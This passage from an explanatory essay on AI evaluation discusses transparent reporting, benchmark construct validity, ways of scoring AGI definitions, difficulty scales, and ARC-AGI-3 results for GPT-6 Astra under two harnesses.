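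Outsiders have little basis for deciding who is right. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes one complainant as an academic working with a researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. An independent examiner would need the prompts, a list of the documents the model could read, the dates of its training data and the logs of its work. If the key idea appears in the logs after several failed approaches, that suggests the model found it itself. If the idea appears in a prompt, or fully formed at the start of the logs, the examiner should look for its source.

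A result achieved with human help can still have value, but a report is misleading if it credits the model with everything that the model and its users did together. Sumner's close supervision of the Bun port helped it succeed, and he described that supervision.

### What Burnell and colleagues recommended

Researchers asked for fuller reporting well before these disputes. In the *Science* article *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), including Mitchell and Ullman, objected to the common habits of summing up a system in a single score and withholding its output and score on each test item.

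One of their examples is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In another, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at detecting breast cancer, but missed some cancers that all six had found. Neither problem was visible in the overall scores.

They made four recommendations:

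1. Break results down by the features of the task that might affect performance, and explain how any overall score combines them.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific abilities, vary the important features systematically and label each item with them.
3. Publish every recorded result for every system on every item.
4. Publish the information about each item that others need for their own analysis.

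The third matters most for selective reporting, because it prevents researchers from omitting failures. The first carries the same risk of false positives as Castillo's 21 tests, so Burnell and colleagues advise choosing the important features in advance where possible and correcting for multiple comparisons.

A 2018 analysis found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results, but it is too old to show much about present practice. The mathematics projects of 2026 suggest that reporting has improved most where the evaluator is not selling the model. The First Proof organisers published nearly everything from their second batch. Epoch AI released its code and problem statements, reported failures as well as successes, and published transcripts of some successful attempts.

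An advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI helped to set up, had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. OpenAI partly did so. It published the number of problems, the average computing cost and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results. It did not name the model, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until the company releases the model and other people can repeat the results.

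Burnell and colleagues found understandable reasons for withholding results. Cleaning and documenting the results takes work that earns little credit, and researchers fear that others will find flaws or publish a follow-up first. Burnell and colleagues suggest that journals and funders require researchers to share their data, and that anyone who reuses it cite the people who collected it. These measures would have less effect on a company that announces results on its own website.

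### What a report should contain

The same records are useful for an informal evaluation, and someone who has tried 30 prompts over a weekend can collect them in a spreadsheet.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The exact text of every prompt, including those the evaluator gave up on, and any standing instructions |
| Runs | The number of runs of each prompt, and the rule for when to stop |
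| Failures | Wrong answers, refusals, crashes and runs that reached a limit, each counted separately |
| Costs | Money, tokens and time for all the runs, with the successful ones shown separately |
| Human help | Who chose the problem, gave hints, pointed out errors, picked the best draft and edited the text |
| Model version | The dated name, settings, tools and harness, and whether outsiders can use the same version |
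| Conflicts of interest | Jobs, shares, funding and early access, and whether the developer could approve or change the text |
| Raw outputs | The complete, unedited answer from every run, with its score |

Early access is a conflict of interest because a reviewer who publishes an unfavourable account may not get early access to the next model. A developer's conflict is larger and more obvious. OpenAI was planning a stock market launch when it released the manuscripts, and Information Age suggests that success in research mathematics could support the idea that its models are approaching AGI.

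An evaluator who shows only a few answers can still say in one sentence where they came from: "I tried 12 puzzles, ran each five times, got nine correct answers out of 60, and print two of them here." That sentence is shorter than either answer and changes what a reader should conclude from them.

### Whether publishing prompts spoils them

The best objection to full reporting is that a published prompt soon becomes a bad test because of data contamination. An evaluator who has spent months writing good prompts therefore has a reason to keep them private, and *First Proof* notes that writing research-level questions takes substantial human effort.

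But the objection applies only to the prompts and answers. An evaluator can keep every prompt secret and still publish the number of prompts, the number of runs, the failures, the costs and the model version. Even private prompts carry the risk Davis warned about once the evaluator has used them.

An evaluator can publish the prompts and still have a usable test for later models. One way is to write two sets of similar items, publish the set used for the report and save the other. Another is to publish an encrypted file of the prompts before the first run and release the key when the items are no longer needed. Readers can then confirm that nobody removed awkward prompts after seeing the results. A trusted outsider could inspect the file before the key is released.

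Epoch AI publishes its problems and plans to deal with contamination afterwards. If someone solves a conjecture before a model's training cutoff, Epoch can leave it out and compare all the models on the rest. This works because the date of each solution is public. It would work less well for a riddle that someone may have answered in an obscure forum. The set of usable problems also shrinks as people solve more of them. A model's failure on a solved problem is still informative, because its training data could have included the solution.

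The objection is weak for OpenAI's unsolved problems. A list of the questions its model failed to answer would not reveal any answers, because the model did not find them.

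## Designing a formal test: abilities, difficulty and validity

A complete record of every attempt shows how a model did on the prompts someone tried, but a claim about an ability also covers prompts that nobody has tried. The evaluator therefore needs a test whose tasks can represent the rest. Such a test needs construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its designers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly. Reasoning, unlike height, is a construct, because a reasoning test gives only a set of answers and somebody has to argue that reasoning produced them.

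### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly half of the benchmarks it reviewed offered no evidence of construct validity. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out papers that did not fit, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 of these and answered a fixed set of questions about how each benchmark defined what it was testing, chose its tasks and scored the answers.

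| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions that authors gave, 47.8% concerned something whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. The tasks in 12.3% of the benchmarks came only from easily available data. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of this with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score would not show that a model can handle larger numbers.

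The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a version of kappa. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything since 2024. Readers have less reason to trust small differences between models when a benchmark lacks a statistical test, but the benchmark can still be valid.

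Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define what the test measures.
2. Measure that and nothing else.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim that the test is valid.

They judge GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems, to be generally valid as a test of school mathematics. Its creators also presented it as a way to probe reasoning, but the problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic too. Models also do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that the original questions were in their training data. A GSM8K score can therefore be good evidence of skill at school mathematics but poor evidence of broader reasoning ability.

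### From a probe to a test

The earlier claim about following written directions through an unfamiliar map can illustrate how to design a test. The evaluator first defines the ability as naming the place where a list of moves ends, given a description of the map. The definition should also state what it excludes, such as reading a map from a picture or planning a route.

The next step is to list the parts of the ability. Here the model has to track its position and which way it is facing, and match the names in the directions to places on the map. Short items for each part help to explain failures. A model that loses track of which way it is facing may do well with "go north" and badly with "turn left", and a single total score would hide that difference.

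The evaluator then describes the full range of tasks, say maps of 10 to 100 places and routes of 2 to 20 moves, and has a program draw items from it at random. Thirty maps the evaluator made by hand would probably reflect the evaluator's habits, such as favoring street grids. A program can also make new maps for each model, which helps prevent contamination.

Evaluators should rate an item's difficulty by features of the task, such as the number of moves it requires. If they call an item hard because the model failed it, the difficulty can't explain the failure. The items should range from very easy to too hard for any current model, so that no model gets a perfect score.

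People then take the test under the same conditions. The comparison would be unfair if the model could write out every step while people had to keep the route in their heads. The number of people needed depends on the claim. Thirty may be enough for a rough average, but a sample of 100 will include only about one person from the top 1%.

Before the first run, the evaluator decides what counts as correct, how many times to run each item, and how to treat unfinished answers. The most common scoring method is exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with a key. In the review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used it at least partly. Exact matching can reject a correct answer in the wrong form, such as "the town library" when the key has "library". Bean and colleagues advise testing separately whether models can produce the required format.

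The last step is to check whether the scores predict anything beyond the test. Scores on the map test should rise and fall with scores on other tests of following directions, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities, which is discriminant validity. Suppose that, across 20 models, the map scores correlate at 0.8 with both another navigation test and a vocabulary test. The map test may then measure little more than each model's overall ability. Correlations of 0.8 with the navigation test and 0.3 with the vocabulary test would be much better evidence that it measures navigation. This check is especially important for language models, because newer models tend to do better at almost everything.

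### The ten domains of "A Definition of AGI"

A test of general intelligence requires the same decisions, but the list of parts is much longer and more open to dispute. In their October 2025 definition of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues took the list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Their co-authors include Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, and Gary Marcus, who had attacked the "Sparks" report.

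CHC theory draws on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people with large vocabularies also tend to know many facts, but are not especially quick at copying symbols, the method groups the vocabulary and fact tests together and separates the symbol-copying test. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the theory's three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. McGrew's list has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six, mostly involving the senses and movement, and arrange the rest into ten domains worth ten points each.

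| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a fact in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding a rule, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
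| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising images, mentally rotating shapes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, simple sums, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The domain scores are more informative than the totals. A third of GPT-5's 30-point lead came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5 gained nothing on either kind of long-term memory. Progress was therefore uneven, and the rise from 27 to 57 doesn't mean the remaining 43 points will follow at the same pace.

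GPT-4's score of zero for reasoning is hard to reconcile with other researchers' findings. It includes zero out of two points for theory of mind, although GPT-4 passed 75% of Kosinski's carefully controlled tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues award only whole points, so a partial ability can apparently earn nothing. The zero more likely means that GPT-4 reasoned too poorly to earn a point than that it couldn't reason at all.

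Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for a person to assess rather than a fixed, automatically scored set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train for the test, and lets evaluators use the best materials available at the time. But graders can reach different totals for the same model, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that each may publish their own estimate. A score for GPT-6 Astra would therefore be hard to compare with GPT-5's 57% unless the graders had used the same materials and standards.

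Aguilera Briones points out that psychologists settled the structure of the list of abilities before the dispute about AI, so nobody can quietly drop an ability after seeing a model fail. He adds that researchers still choose how to adapt the tests to machines and what weights to use, and that they have to disclose these choices.

### How the scores are combined

McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split it into two domains, so long-term memory counts for 20% of the total. If they had kept it as one domain and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

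Other reasonable weights move the total further, even though GPT-5's abilities stay the same. If storage alone counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each, and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%, it would score 74%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and acknowledge that other weights would be defensible.

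Adding up the domain scores also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the AGI score is an arithmetic mean. (The paper gives GPT-5's total as 58%, but the published domain scores add up to 57%.) In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system with 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage still gets nine points towards general intelligence from speed. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent.

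A geometric mean penalises such gaps. For ten domain scores x₁ to x₁₀, each between 0 and 1, it is

(x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

A single zero makes the whole product zero. The table shows how the overall score of a system with full marks in nine domains changes with its score in the tenth.

| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
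| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |

The geometric mean reflects the idea that a general system can't lack an entire ability, but it is very sensitive to scores near zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0% overall because both scored 0% for memory storage, which hides a large difference between them. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for storage, its geometric mean would be 39%. A grader's decision about one minor task could therefore change the result more than several years of progress in mathematics.

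Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which supports requiring a minimum score in every domain more than it supports adding the scores together. A minimum seems the better rule because a claim of general intelligence is a claim about breadth, but each domain's test must be sound, or one badly designed test could decide the result.

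### DeepMind's proposal

Google DeepMind has avoided using a single total score. In 2023 it proposed Levels of AGI, which ranks systems in stages by how capable and how general they are. The March 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues adds a plan for measuring progress. It lists ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

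The plan is to test a system on many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. A single task format can inflate or depress scores, so each faculty needs tasks in several formats.

Scores relative to people are easier to interpret than points, but they can still mislead. Burnell and colleagues say that a hypothetical system that beats the median person on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world contexts. Few people would meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities are correlated, so the true share would be higher, but being above the median on everything is still a much more demanding standard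 than being as good as a typical person.

Burnell and colleagues also differ from Hendrycks and colleagues on tools. They want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and to judge what it can do regardless of how it does it. A system with a built-in file of notes could then do well on memory tasks, although Hendrycks and colleagues would give it no credit for the notes. Testing the whole system is more useful for predicting what a product will do, but a good result may be due to the harness as much as to the model. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare crediting the model for its tools to calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

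The proposal is a plan for a test and does not yet provide evidence about any model. The paper's profiles describe imaginary systems because many of the tests did not exist. When Google announced the framework on 17 March 2026, Burnell and colleagues also launched a public competition on the data-science platform Kaggle to build the missing tests.

### Rating what each task demands

Averages also depend on how hard the questions are, and better weights don't fix this. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues address the problem in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, April 2026) by measuring tasks and models on the same scales. José Hernández-Orallo is the paper's last author.

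The first step is to rate each task on 18 scales. A written rubric for each scale describes what a demand of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or "5 and above" looks like. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. A classic false-belief story might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The other two scales measure things that make a task harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unusual the task is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. Volume reflects how long the task would take a competent person. A model that gets each easy sum right 95% of the time will pass an item that requires ten correct sums only about 60% of the time, assuming independent errors. The researchers also record the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for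 a question with four options.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of the items and agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. This shows that GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as people did, but not that the rubrics describe what makes a task hard for a machine.

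### Estimating ability from difficulty

The next step is to run a model on the items and see how its success rate falls as the demand rises. A simple version of the curve is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

Here P is the probability of success, d is the difficulty of the item, θ is the model's ability, and a controls how steeply success falls. When difficulty equals ability, P is 50%. For an invented model with θ = 3.2 and a = 1.5, the formula gives:

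| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 96% | 86% | 57% | 23% | 6% |

A model with an ability of 3.2 can therefore fail some tasks below difficulty 3.2 and solve some above it. With a flatter curve, at a = 0.5, it would succeed 65% of the time at difficulty 2 and 40% at difficulty 4.

The example also shows why average scores from different tests are hard to compare. On a test with 80 items at difficulty 2 and 20 at difficulty 4, the invented model (with a = 1.5) would average 73%. With 20 items at difficulty 2 and 80 at difficulty 4, it would average 36%, although its ability is still 3.2.

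Real test items make several demands at once. To estimate ability on one scale, the researchers use only items on which no other demand is higher. In the March 2025 preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of the natural sciences. About 3,800 of the 16,108 items qualified. The model got 62% of them right, and the fitted curve put its ability at 4.3. Making 500 copies of each level-5 item would lower the average score to below 40% but leave the ability estimate at 4.3.

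The method can explain results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of the mathematics benchmark OlymMATH, 59.1% on the science test GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. All four are presented as tests of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues estimated the model's quantitative reasoning at 4.5, while a typical GSM8K item demands only 2 and hard OlymMATH items demand 4 or 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH problems, but the model did slightly worse on it because GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. Looking at only the highest or lowest of these scores could mislead someone about how well the model reasons.

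The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required a good deal of several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so they could not distinguish a fairly good model from an excellent one. Evaluators can therefore use the ratings to check whether a benchmark follows Bean and colleagues' second and third recommendations before running any models.

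### How well the ratings predict success

If the scales measure something real, they should predict success on items the model has not yet tried. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models, the strongest being OpenAI's o1. For each model, they trained a small statistical program to predict success from the 18 demand ratings and the guessing measure. They judged its predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to a randomly chosen item it failed. Chance performance is 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

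| Items the program had to predict | AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

The figures are averages that give stronger models more weight. Calibration error is the gap between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points. A Llama model trained to predict success directly from the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it reached only 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about difficulty. The Llama model also needed 300 hours on a graphics chip for each model it predicted, while the simpler program needed four seconds on a laptop, not counting the time to produce the ratings.

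Microsoft's web article about the project, *ADeLe*, describes the result as roughly 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which isn't the same as accuracy. For example, the model o1 solved 84% of the items, so always predicting success for it would be 84% accurate but give an AUROC of only 0.5.

The predictions are least reliable on new benchmarks, where an evaluator most needs them. There, the program would rank one pair in four in the wrong order. Reliability fell most for reasoning models, which are the most similar to the frontier models of 2026. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty with strong models to a shortage of very hard items, so a test of current models would need many more items at level 5 and above.

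The prediction results also support the demand ratings more directly than the ability scores, because the program learned from the ratings and each model's past results without using the ability scores. A set of scales can't reveal weaknesses in abilities it doesn't measure, and these 18 scales don't measure long-term memory, the domain in which GPT-5 scored zero. The scales also apply only to text, and most of the items are questions with a single answer, so they show little about how well a model can work on a project for days.

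*Scales++* (2025), a paper by other researchers, uses ratings on 16 of the scales to select small subsets of benchmark items, which makes testing cheaper.

### Whether human abilities fit machines

The main objection to using human psychology is that machine abilities may be organised differently. CHC theory groups tests together because people who do well on one tend to do well on another. These correlations come from human brains, development and schooling. A language model has none of these, so the same tests might not correlate in models. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage would be very strange for a person.

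Factor analysis of language models has not produced an agreed alternative. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Burnell and others that found three factors, which looked like reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found only one general factor. The number of factors found depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers include, and both change every few months.

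Hendrycks and colleagues, who regard humans as the only existing example of general intelligence, can reasonably reply that a machine that can't remember yesterday has not matched a well-educated adult, however its other abilities are organised. Burnell and colleagues concede more, saying that some human faculties probably don't matter for AI systems and presenting their list as a practical starting point.

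These replies defend using human abilities as a standard, but not using them to predict what a machine will do. In people, the ability to repeat a list of digits backwards helps predict how well they will follow complicated instructions, which psychologists know because they have measured both in many people. A model might repeat thousands of digits perfectly and still lose track of a simple request, so researchers have to establish each of these connections again for machines.

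Zhou and colleagues go further towards meeting the objection. They leave out working memory and processing speed, which they consider not very informative about AI, and they estimate each model's abilities without reference to other models or to correlations among people. But they still built some human assumptions into their scales, since they adapted the general abilities from research on humans and animals as well as AI, and wanted scales that people could understand.

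The better defence of the scales is that they predict success. Zhou and colleagues compared them with two other ways of classifying tasks, including Bloom's taxonomy, a list of educational goals that ranges from recalling facts to evaluating arguments. Neither predicted success nearly as well. The same kind of comparison could help settle whether a disputed human ability belongs in a test for machines. For example, researchers could write a rubric for working memory, add its ratings to the existing 18, and see whether predictions for new benchmarks improve.

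## Testing how a system learns unfamiliar tasks: ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues and the 18 scales of Zhou and colleagues mostly measure what a model can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a test of intelligence should instead measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. He turned this proposal into a series of puzzle and game benchmarks called ARC-AGI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on the latest, ARC-AGI-3, and people began arguing about whether AGI had arrived.

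### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's full definition covers a range of tasks and takes account of a system's priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from these to the tasks. In simplified form, a system's credit for each task is

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks. Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test differs from what the system has practised.

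Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent because it needed a millionth of the experience. The second program's developer could train it on many more games, but it might still play badly at a game it hadn't been trained on. This is why Chollet discounts skill that comes from large amounts of training data.

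The formula is hard to apply to a language model, because the evaluator would need to know how much relevant experience the training data contained. The ARC-AGI benchmarks avoid this problem by using puzzles that are meant to be new to everyone and to require only "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. This works only as long as the puzzles are unfamiliar. Aguilera Briones objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

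### How models overtook ARC-AGI-1 and 2

ARC-AGI-1 came out with the 2019 paper. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a brute-force search. Scores rose sharply from late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, followed in March 2025, and that year's competition winner scored 24%. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* later cited 52.9% for GPT-5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's best score was 91.25% by December 2026.

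Some of this progress may have come from practice. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains that the hidden test puzzles resembled the public ones, so a model could generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on them. The foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks, believes this happened, whether or not developers intended it. It points out that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of numbers with no mention of ARC, still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as ARC does. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but it can't show how much of the score depended on it.

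### Right grids, unintended rules

A correct grid is also weak evidence that the solver found the intended rule. ConceptARC, a collection of 480 easier puzzles, tests this by varying simple concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) describes an early comparison in which people solved 91% of the puzzles, the best competition program 52% and GPT-4 25%.

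*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on the puzzles, asking each model to state its rule as well as produce the grid. Researchers classified each rule by hand as capturing the intended idea, fitting the examples in an unintended way, or wrong. The models often gave unintended rules for correct grids, and people's rules captured the intended idea more often than the models' did.

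For instance, suppose that every example in a puzzle requires the solver to delete the top object, which also happens to have the highest-numbered colour. A model that receives the grid as numbers could delete the object with the highest number without considering position. It would still be right on any test grid where the top object has the highest number.

The comparison is limited because the researchers had people's rules only for puzzles those people had solved, and because the rule a model writes down may not be the one it used. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes a further check using control versions of the puzzles, only some of which change the underlying structure.

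### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 simple games. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the player gets no instructions beyond being told to win. The player has to discover what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to achieve it.

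Each game has several levels, and the first is an easy tutorial. The designers tested the games with a million random moves to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. Testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer's servers. ARC Prize requires developers not to retain the data, but acknowledges in its testing policy that some could still leak.

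The foundation designed the hidden games to have different mechanics from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less. The paper describes the hidden games as significantly harder than the public ones, but the foundation's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. This inconsistency matters because ARC Prize compares scores on the two sets to look for overfitting.

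### Scoring a level

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the model's number of actions on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, the scores are:

| Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 9 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |

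Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the game's score and the last 5/15. A model that completes only the first four can get at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it plays. The total score is the average of the scores for all the games.

Models that perform very differently can therefore get the same score. A model that completes all five levels with 58% more actions than the baseline gets about 40%, and so does one that matches the baseline on three levels and never finishes the fourth. A score of 40% does not mean that a model solved 40% of the games.

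### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and none of them had seen it before. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved.

The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two testers completed each one, not that a typical person completes them all. In total, testers fully solved the 25 public games in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* is therefore misleading in reporting that human testers solve essentially all of the games.

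For each level, ARC Prize sets the baseline at the median number of actions among the people who completed it, leaving out everyone who failed. If an even number of people completed the level, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, so when only two people finished, the baseline is the count of whoever took more actions.

The comparison between people at 100% and models below 1% uses two different measures. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people solved, while a model's figure depends on how far it got and how many actions it took. In a forum post, momom2 pointed out this difference and called the comparison "basically p-hacking", which goes too far because ARC Prize published its rules and applied them to every model. A fairer comparison would score the average tester with the same formula as the models. OpenAI estimates that score at 48% on the public games.

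### Two scores for one model

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported much higher scores for Astra, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember between moves. OpenAI had drawn attention to this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. One screen takes at least 4,096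 characters, so the model could see no more than about 42 past screens.

OpenAI kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that the harness had caused the low score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found the same kind of gap.

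| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Notes that it chooses to write in its visible replies | Its hidden reasoning state as well, with compaction of long conversations |
| Question the score answers | How do models compare under the same minimal conditions? | How well does the model do with the memory features its developer built for it? |
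| Astra's best score | 62.7%, at maximum reasoning effort | 99.9%, at high reasoning effort |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

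The Provider Adapter score is arguably the better one for comparing Astra with people. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a person who had to rebuild every plan from brief notes would probably play much worse. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and someone who agrees can reasonably count the missing 37 points against Astra.

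### What the other runs add

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score is the best of six runs. Taking the best run hardly affects the Provider Adapter result, since the worst run still scored 96.7%. The Standard scores vary much more, and Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize's policy is to run each setting once and not to average, so nobody can tell whether that difference was due to chance.

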